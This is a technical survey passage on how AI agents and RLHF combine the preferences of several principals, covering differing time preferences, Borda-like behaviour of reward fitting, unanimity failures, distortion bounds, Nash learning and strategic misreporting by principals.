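*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) gives an example in which the two principals receive identical rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, they each pay $1 million and earn nothing, and from then on they each earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan, in millions of dollars.

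| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. Compared with never expanding, Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 2.5 whenever they expand, each valued in the year they do it. Valued at the start, Alice's gain shrinks by a third and Bob's loss by two thirds with each year of delay. The total therefore changes by −0.5 if they expand at once, +0.5 if they wait one year and +0.61 if they wait two, and the gain declines with longer delays.

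The weights lead to the same answer. Each year Alice's weight is multiplied by 2/3 and Bob's by 1/3, so hers doubles relative to his. Both owners can work out these changes in advance, unlike changes that depend on evidence. Expanding now is better than waiting another year once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. From equal weights, the ratio goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so the agent expands after two years. If Bob had negotiated ten times Alice's weight at the start, the agent would expand after five years. The agent eventually expands if Alice's starting weight is positive, so the weights the owners negotiate determine only the date.

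An agent without a clock can't tell which year it is, so it must expand at once, never expand, or expand with the same probability each year. Bahmani and colleagues calculate that expanding with a probability of 1/4 each year gives a total of 13.67, which is better than either deterministic choice. But this policy is dominated, because it is worth 10 to Alice and 3.67 to Bob, while waiting exactly one year gives Alice 10.33 and Bob the same 3.67. With a single discount factor, a memoryless policy can match the returns of any other policy by reproducing its occupancy table. Here each owner's discount factor produces a different table, and a memoryless policy may not be able to match both.

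### The agent that keeps postponing

An agent can also go wrong by making a new plan each year with equal weights. In the first year, it decides to expand two years later. A year later it faces the same problem with the same weights, so it again decides to wait two years, and it never expands. The total is 13.5, and Bob gets his favourite outcome although nobody chose to favour him.

Foresight doesn't help in this case. With equal weights, expanding now has the lowest total in the table, so the agent will put it off regardless of what it expects to do later.

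In a more extreme example from Pitis, a person can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2 in total, slightly more than the 3 from always working. But someone who replans each morning will always play that day and plan to start work the next, so they never work and get a total of only 1.

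Replanning is safe as long as the agent carries the shifted weights forward instead of resetting them.

### Is the drift fair?

Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining the utilities of people who differ in patience must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this proof relies on a hidden assumption, which they call time invariance, that the group must rank future plans the same way at every date. If the group drops this assumption and lets the weights on its members' utilities shift with their discount factors, it can be time-consistent without a dictator. A designer therefore has to choose between keeping the original plan and giving the principals the same weights at every date.

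Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner splits it equally. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent most of her half, and Bertha has saved much of hers. A time-invariant planner would again divide what remains equally, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would probably find this unfair because Ada has already had her share, which a planner that ignores the past can't take into account.

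The drift can become extreme. *On Time-Consistent Policy Rules for Heterogeneous Discounting Programs* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2015) describes a planner dividing an economy's output between a patient and an impatient person. If the planner follows a plan fixed at the start, the impatient person's consumption eventually falls towards zero. If the planner instead decides again every period, knowing it will keep doing so, and weights the two people equally, they always consume equal amounts. In one worked example, deciding again every period was better for the impatient person but lowered total welfare as judged at the start. Competitive markets can produce a similar drift. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved Frank Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient household ends up owning all the capital in an economy where households can't borrow.

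In the hotel example, the drift looks less harsh on Bob because his influence shrinks in later years, which he cares much less about. Judged from the start, waiting two years gives Bob 89% of the difference between his worst and best outcomes in the table and gives Alice 44% of hers. The starting weights are more open to dispute. Earning $3 million a year forever is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob only because she gives more weight to future years. If the designer scaled their utilities so that a steady income counted equally for both, Alice would start with half of Bob's weight and the hotel would wait three years.

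The case for a fixed plan is weaker when new principals replace old ones. In Millner and Heal's second example, a nation decides each year how much oil to extract, and each generation has its own opinion about how much to leave for the next. They think each generation will probably make its own decision, although they don't claim that it should. Similarly, new partners in a firm never agreed to the original plan and didn't receive the early benefits meant to make up for their loss of influence.

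Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights carry over from step to step but move part of the way back to their current starting values. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 controls how much carries over. Pitis tested it on the work-and-play example, with the person's tastes changing over the first ten steps until they wanted to play only once every ten steps. With $\eta=1$, the person played once and then worked forever. This was worth 3.2 judged from the start, but it didn't reflect the new tastes. With $\eta=0.9$, the person played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every ten steps, which was worth 3.105. Planning afresh each time was worth only 2.635. A small amount of forgetting therefore let the agent adapt with little loss of value.

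Too much forgetting would bring back the postponement. If the hotel's agent measures the weights relative to Alice's discount factor and replans each year, it still expands after two years with $\eta=0.9$ but never expands with $\eta=0.7$.

### Would Bob keep to the agreement?

After two years, Bob has had the benefit of the delay and faces a loss of 2.5, so he has an incentive to veto the expansion or reset the agent's weights if he can. Alice is tempted earlier, because she would rather expand at once. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) prove that two players who differ in patience can benefit from trading payoffs over time, but that self-interest alone can't sustain many of these trades, however patient the players are.

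Some laboratory evidence is encouraging. In Agranov, Kim and Yariv's *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (2023), pairs of people played a game in which one got 6 points and the other got 1 if they coordinated, and both got nothing if they didn't. After each round, each player's payoffs had a fixed chance of continuing to count, which served as a discount factor. When the chances were 30% for one player and 90% for the other, in 93% of games the impatient player took the 6 points for the first few rounds and the patient player took them afterwards. The players could discuss a plan before each game, and nobody broke an agreement of this kind.

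However, those agreements were easy to keep. A player who broke one would normally get nothing instead of 1 point, and by the fourth round there was less than a 3% chance that the impatient player's payoffs still counted. Bob, by contrast, would gain by breaking his agreement, and he expects to still be around to benefit. The owners of a shared agent therefore need to decide at the start who can change its plan. Requiring both signatures for any change would protect each owner from the other.

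If the rewards are money, Alice and Bob can do even better. Suppose they expand at once, and Alice covers all of Bob's costs in return for all of his extra earnings. Bob continues to get $3 million a year, which is worth 4.5 to him. Alice loses $5 million in the first year and gets $9 million a year after that, which is worth 13 to her. Both do better than they would by waiting two years. Alice needs to have the money for this, and she should buy the extra earnings outright so that the deal doesn't depend on Bob making payments later. A designer should look for trades like this before asking an agent to find a compromise date.

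### Finding the best policy

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1991) had already shown that, with finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy that eventually stops depending on the time, and had given an algorithm for finding one. Bahmani and colleagues show that the computation can be fast. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the most patient principal, using the next most patient to break ties, and so on. This is the long-run policy. For the hotel, it is to expand.
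2. Calculate how much each principal would gain or lose by departing from it once. Delaying the expansion by a year costs Alice 0.67 and gains Bob 1.67. For later years, multiply each figure by the principal's discount factor once per year. The net gain is 1 in the first year and 0.11 in the second, and it is negative from then on.
3. Work backwards from the point after which no departure can help, choosing the best action for each state and time step.

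The closer the discount factors are, the more time steps the agent has to consider. In a small example, factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 require 762 steps, while factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249 require 120,324. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, if the factors are "reasonably spaced". Factors are reasonably spaced if, when they are sorted from largest to smallest, $1/(\lambda_i/\lambda_{i+1}-1)$ is at most polynomial in the problem's size for each neighbouring pair.

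Finding the best memoryless policy is harder than finding the best policy that can use a clock. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even for two principals with identical rewards. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. In their proof, the agent can reach the same state by a short path or a long one, and the best action there depends on which path it took. An agent with a clock can act differently depending on when it arrives, but a memoryless agent has to choose one action for both paths, and choosing well across many such states amounts to solving a logic puzzle.

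They also timed their method on randomly generated problems with two actions per state, using an ordinary desktop computer:

- With two principals, the running time grew linearly as the number of states rose to 2,000.
- With six principals and up to 100,000 states, the method remained practical, but this leaves out the time for the first step, which dominated the total.
- With 30 states, the running time grew steadily, without any explosion, as the number of principals rose from 2 to 101.
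- With 30 states and two principals, it took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, under 0.02 seconds when it was about four times as large, and about 0.01 seconds at sixteen times.

Real principals may be much closer in patience than this. For annual discount rates of 3% and 5%, the ratio of the discount factors is only about 1.02, so the agent might have to look about 14 times as many steps ahead as at a ratio of 1.32. That still seems manageable for problems of this size. The method also requires the designer to know the transition probabilities and every principal's discount factor, and principals may have reason to misstate how patient they are.

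## Learning preferences from many people's comparisons

The methods described so far start from each principal's utilities or rankings. Developers of language models usually learn these by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits a single reward function to them. When people disagree, this fitting also determines how much each person's preferences count.

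### From choices to a reward

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

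$$\mathcal L=\sum\log\Big(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons, with $y^+$ the answer that the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the base model's. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. When $\lambda$ is small, a slight difference in reward can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot.

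This procedure makes sense if everyone wants the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes. If 60% of people choose one answer over another, the fit treats this as noisy evidence that the first is slightly better. But the 60% could also come from a majority that mildly prefers the first answer and a minority that strongly dislikes it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't generally reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even if each person in it follows their own Bradley-Terry model.

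### Why the fit amounts to a Borda count

We can work out what the compromise is if there is unlimited data and each answer's reward can take any value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof:

1. Adjust the reward of one answer $y$ until the loss stops falling. At that point, the share of comparisons that the model expects $y$ to win equals the share it actually wins:

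$$\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is an answer drawn at random from those that people compare.

2. The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers $y$ to a random alternative.
3. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

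So the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, the same rule that Alamdari and colleagues applied to policies. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does not use a separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three summaries of a text and equal numbers of three types of people. The table below shows each type's utilities, and its last column follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

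| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but gets the highest reward. Types A and C each choose it over the short one 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time. Type B cares three times as much about this choice as A or C does, but a probability can't fall below zero, so B's strong preference has slightly less effect than the mild preferences of A and C combined. If people never made mistakes, the medium summary would win 67% of its comparisons and the others 42% each.

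There is a case for choosing the medium summary, and maximin would choose it too, because it is the only one that gives everybody something. But the developer never decided to favour compromises, and the result also depends on things unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as how often people see each alternative. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and another type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. It also gets the highest reward if the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives that people see, but the first answer gets the highest reward if that share is 4%. This change happens even with infinitely many comparisons, so more data wouldn't help.

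Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Average utility, however, favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

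If developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting, as many do, the reward instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. In the summary example, this widens the medium summary's lead, since it beats both of the others.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the first does at least as well against any third answer, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from features of the answer. In the simplest version, a language model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

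*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting such a linear reward can rank answer b above answer a even when every person prefers a and the developer has everyone's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and every other convex loss that never falls as an error grows, except those minimized when all rewards are zero.

The two features in their construction could be detail and politeness. Answer a scores (2, 1) on them, b scores (1, 1) and c scores (0, 0). Two thirds of the people like both features but care much more about politeness, so they rank a first, then b, then c. The other third want as little detail as possible and rank the answers in reverse. People therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives a, b and c evenly spaced rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Going from b to a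 adds one unit of detail. Going from c to b adds one unit of each feature but raises the reward by the same amount, so the model gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and politeness a weight of zero.

We now add a close copy of each answer c that is slightly less detailed and slightly more polite. The majority prefers the copy because it is more polite, and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fitted reward counts only detail, so it ranks the copy below c. If the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them hardly changes the weights, and the unanimous preference stays reversed.

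Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this failure to a limit on the total size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair of answers, a large difference in reward increases the loss whichever answer it favors, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Fitting the model puts this limited weight where it reduces the loss most, on comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. A unanimous preference between two similar answers therefore has little influence. The same failure can occur with only one person if the developer caps the size of the weights.

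A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. Three voters and two features are enough for a counterexample, but the counterexamples need more answers as the model grows. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers fail in the same way.

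These theorems show that a failure is possible but don't show that it is common. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, and are more concerned about training on a few written principles, where an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. The same concern applies to an agent with two or three principals, who will often agree about a pair of answers. An agent that reverses their shared preference chooses a dominated option.

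### Three repairs

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the reward to majority preferences alone. They proved that no linear rule of this kind can always respect unanimity, because majority preferences look the same whether a bare majority or everyone agrees. Their own rule fills the ranking one place at a time, choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule respects unanimity, and it follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. But it assumes that a linear reward could produce each person's ranking, which a developer can't check without asking for complete rankings.

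Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy dropped that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026). They add a small adjustment to each answer's linear reward, and use a linear program to find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the program drops some of them. The adjustments exist only for answers that people have already ranked, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each pair it ranks wrongly. The developer can then use the linear part alone to score new answers. The paper also identifies a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

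They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a public question. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed, for 500 questions at a time.

| Preferences reversed | Standard Bradley-Terry fit | Second linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
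| Majority, not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The program also took about a quarter of the time. Reversals of unanimous preferences occur in real data, though not often. The improvement was measured on the same rankings that the program had fitted, using 768 features for 2,000 statements, so it may be smaller for new answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy's fix keeps the standard loss and changes the data. When the reward is linear, a comparison affects the fit only through the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. They prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody has compared. With such data, moving the reward's weights closer to a person's own priorities always reduces that person's part of the loss. If the weights reverse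 a unanimous preference, some change brings them closer to everyone's priorities at once, so they can't be the best fit.

Even if the comparisons cover the directions evenly, the fit may still go against a majority. Developers can rescale each difference to the same length, but getting even coverage could mean collecting many new comparisons. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. For a small group of principals, Nasipuri and colleagues' approach seems more practical because it works with whatever comparisons are available.

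### How much average utility a method can lose

Respecting unanimity is a low bar. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well these methods serve people on average. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means that people choose the answer they value more with greater reliability. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of two averages:

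$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than

$$K=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a population whose choices reveal nothing. Take $\beta=5$, and suppose about 20% of people value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value a at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs. Every comparison looks like a coin toss, and no method can find a, although its average utility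 is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

Standard RLHF without the KL penalty picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most $K^2$. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $K$ | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty, $K^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
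| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people choose almost at random, the methods hardly differ and lose little. As people become more reliable, their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel, and the possible loss grows.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It does without a reward and works directly with the majorities. For two answers $x$ and $y$, let the margin $M(x,y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ minus the share who prefer $y$. A lottery $p$ over answers is a maximal lottery if it at least ties with every other lottery $q$:

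$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p,\,y\sim q}\,[M(x,y)]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }q$$

If one answer beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the answers. Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery then picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Against A, it loses by 10 points when it picks B and wins by 30 when it picks C, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against B and C is also zero.

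A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Nash learning trains the model against versions of itself. It aims for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time against any other policy. This policy may choose among answers at random, as language models usually do already.

The guarantee follows because the Nash policy at least ties with the policy that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues enclose the curve of choice probabilities between two straight lines, and use these to show that a tie limits the gap in average utility between the two policies. This step loosens the bound by a factor of $K$, and the proof for the Borda count has to use it twice.

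The penalty for diverging from the base model greatly widens the gap between the methods. Gölz and colleagues treat this penalty as a cap on the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$, and if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion may be unbounded. Nash learning's guarantee of $K$ holds for any base model, cap or way of choosing pairs.

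The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. With $\beta=5$, suppose 3% of people value only b, at 1, while the other 97% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The base model almost never gives c, and the cap prevents training from changing this, so the choice is effectively between a, with an average utility of 0.19, and b, with 0.03. But if c appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as a or b, the rewards depend almost entirely on how each does against c. Answer b wins 3.6% of those comparisons, mostly because of the minority, while a wins 3.2%. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and trains the model to produce the answer that 97% of people consider worthless. Direct comparisons between a and b would favor a, but they are too rare to affect the fit.

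This example depends on people comparing answers that the base model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the base model itself. The bounds also describe the worst case, so they don't measure how much a typical population loses. Nash learning can still choose bland answers. In the summary example, it would also choose the medium one, which narrowly beats both of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that exact duplicates of an answer don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can.

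Average utility is also just one possible goal, and it can be high even when one group of users does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether the same guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

### What to ask each person

If half of the people strongly prefer one answer, half strongly prefer the other, and each person makes one comparison, each answer wins half the time. The result would be the same if nobody had a preference. A designer who wants to maximise the product of utilities, or help the worst off, needs to distinguish these two cases.

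Asking each person about the same pair twice can distinguish people who are indifferent from people who have a preference. Indifferent people will repeat their first choice half the time, while people with a preference of 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale will repeat it 91% of the time. This assumes that people judge afresh each time instead of remembering their first answer, so asking about related pairs is probably better in practice.

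*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) analyzes what a designer can learn from different amounts of data when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per person is enough to estimate the average person's weights, and so to choose an answer with roughly the highest average utility. With $k$ comparisons per person, the designer can estimate the first $k$ moments of the distribution of weights, which include how spread out people's views are. Two comparisons, or one in which the person also states how strong the preference is, are enough in principle to identify the whole distribution, but much less efficiently. The designer can also learn how strong preferences are by asking people to choose the best of three answers or by recording how long they take to decide.

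Extra comparisons from each person help only if the method tracks who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods pool the choices. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to direct preference optimisation that uses a second choice from each person to estimate how much people disagree.

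Even complete information about people's choices would leave each person's zero point unknown. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum ranks answers the same way whichever zero points the designer assumes. Maximin and the Nash product need further information, such as a standard answer that counts as zero for everyone. A weighted sum still needs a common unit, which the designer can infer from choices only by assuming how careless each person is.

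Comparisons of single answers also miss some preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two separate decisions, each of which gives one good to one of two people. Someone who wants each person to get one good has no reason to favour either person in either decision on its own. Their preference is about how the two decisions combine, so they can express it only by comparing whole policies.

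### Whose feedback to collect

Asking everyone many questions is expensive, so some developers use AI to predict people's choices. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of questions among real people. Their method scores each possible question using the expected error in the AI's prediction, the weight the designer gives the person, and how badly the predictions have represented that person so far. It asks the question with the highest score, updates the measure of how badly the person has been represented, and repeats.

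Choosing questions only to improve average accuracy can leave a group badly represented, even when there is enough money to represent every group adequately. Ding and colleagues prove that if the groups don't overlap, some set of weights avoids this problem. In their training experiments, simulated users with synthetic preferences answered 20% of the questions and AI answered the rest. When the weights favoured one chosen group and the users whom the AI predicted worst, the trained model closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. Real people may be harder to predict than these simulated users.

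This matters most for a public system with millions of users. An agent with a few principals can ask each of them many questions, fit a separate reward for each one, and combine the rewards with a rule the principals have agreed on. Shirali and colleagues prove that even when every type of user labels every comparison, a method that trains one policy directly can find the policy with the highest average utility only by discarding all the comparisons on which the types disagree. To use those comparisons, developers have to train individual reward models. That would be impractical for millions of users but is manageable for two or three principals, and the agent most needs data on the cases where they disagree.

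## When principals can gain by misreporting

A principal who knows how an agent combines preferences can often get a better result by misstating their own. Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant picks the plan with the highest sum of reported utilities. If both are honest, it picks Q, with a total of 13. If Ben doubles his numbers, R totals 20 and Q totals 19, so the assistant picks R and Ben gets 9 instead of 6. Ana can get P in the same way, so each has a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

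Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 prevents this trick, but Ben can still lie about the plans between his best and worst. His honest scores are 1 for R, 0.75 for T and 0.625 for Q. If he reports 0.95 for T and 0.3 for Q, T has the highest total and he gets 7 instead of 6. If Ana and Ben both claim that only their favourite plan is worth anything, P and R tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss gives Ana 6 and Ben 5 on average, compared with 7 and 6 if both had been honest.

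Other rules have the same weakness. Under the Borda count, Ben can get T by misreporting his ranking as T, R, S, Q, P. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard RLHF gives the people who label its data a similar incentive to misreport, because it behaves like a Borda count.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximin can be manipulated too, using an example with two people and two possible answers. Answer a has half a unit of each of two features, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. One person cares only about the first feature, and the other cares about both equally. Maximin picks a. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, a looks worthless to them, and maximin picks b instead.

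In another of their examples, one liar destroys nearly all of the possible welfare. Everyone else wants answer a. Answer b gives the liar a tiny benefit and the others nothing, but it scores high on a feature that nobody cares about, such as how unusual its font is. The liar gets b chosen by claiming to care intensely about the font.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies training that maximises a sum of the rewards groups report, minus a penalty for changing the model. All groups' rewards must be on a common scale. If a group's honest reward for its least favourite answer is above zero, and it doesn't value all answers equally, it can gain by reporting a lower reward for that answer, whatever the other groups report.

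### Gibbard's theorems

A rule is strategyproof if no principal can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes almost everything. Allan Gibbard published it in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Like Arrow's theorem, it starts from individual rankings, and it covers any voting rule that meets three conditions:

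1. The rule picks a single option without using chance.
2. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
3. At least three options can win.

The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, where one fixed person always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Gibbard's version covers any procedure, including one where people grade the options or an agent watches how they behave. Someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do, unless one person dictates or only two outcomes are possible.

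Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. If there are at least three options, every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery, with fixed odds, over rules of two kinds. Rules of the first kind depend on only one person's report, and rules of the second kind allow only two options to ever win. If the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, only random dictatorship remains, which draws one person at random and chooses that person's favourite.

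For Ana and Ben, an equal random dictatorship is a coin toss between P and R. Ana's report matters only if she wins the toss, and then she wants the assistant to know her real favourite. But Q dominates this toss, which is worth only 6 to Ana and 5 to Ben. The flaw can be seen only before the toss, because P and R are each Pareto optimal. Ana and Ben could agree to replace the toss with Q, but if the assistant accepts such deals, a principal can again gain by lying. Ben could claim that Q is no better for him than the toss and hold out for a lottery that favours R.

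The loss can be much larger with more people. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total, however much data it has. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, but a random dictator never picks it, so the total is only about 1. A rule limited to two options fixed in advance will probably miss it too if there are many options.

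### Learning from what people do for themselves

Fickinger and colleagues try to discourage lying in multi-principal assistance games, where an agent learns what several people want by watching what they do. In the version they study most, people first do some work for themselves, and the agent then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. To mislead the agent, people have to pass up the work that suits them best.

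If people don't care about the results of their own work, Gibbard's theorem applies and they lose nothing by lying. A common learning method then makes lying easy, because it looks for a policy that matches the average of everyone's demonstrations. If an agent sets an office thermostat this way and Ben has set 24 degrees, Ana can get the 20 degrees she wants by setting 16. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration in more complex tasks too, so the calculation isn't hard enough to prevent lying.

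Fickinger and colleagues also give the real example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such remarks.

Their bandit game shows how large those consequences must be. Each of several actions is worth a fixed amount to each person. Everyone takes $T$ turns, choosing an action and collecting its reward each time. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. It counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote, then carries out the action with the most votes once.

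To cast a false vote, a person must choose something other than their favourite on about half of their turns. If the favourite beats the next best action by more than $\varepsilon$, this costs at least $T\varepsilon/2$. The robot's single action can't be worth more than $C$, the upper limit on rewards, so Fickinger and colleagues conclude that lying never pays if

$$T>\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose three actions are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana. She needs more than ten turns of her own for the robot's one turn. If the robot were going to repeat its action 1,000 times, she would need more than 10,000 turns.

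A second version of the paper covers whole courses of action. For people to report honestly, they must care about the results of their own work more than $M/\gamma$ times as much as they care about the robot's, where $M$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and a lower one. The paper takes $M$ from a single step, which is enough only if the robot acts for one step; for longer runs, $M$ has to be the largest total reward. In a small simulated grid world, a person with a reason to mislead the robot became honest only when they cared roughly 100 times as much about their own work as about the robot's.

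A useful agent will rarely meet this condition. People get an agent to do most of the work, and the more it does, the more they can gain by misleading it. A household robot that will cook for years affects a family's meals far more than the few dinners the family cooks to teach it. The condition is more realistic when the agent learns from records of work that people did before they knew an agent would learn from it.

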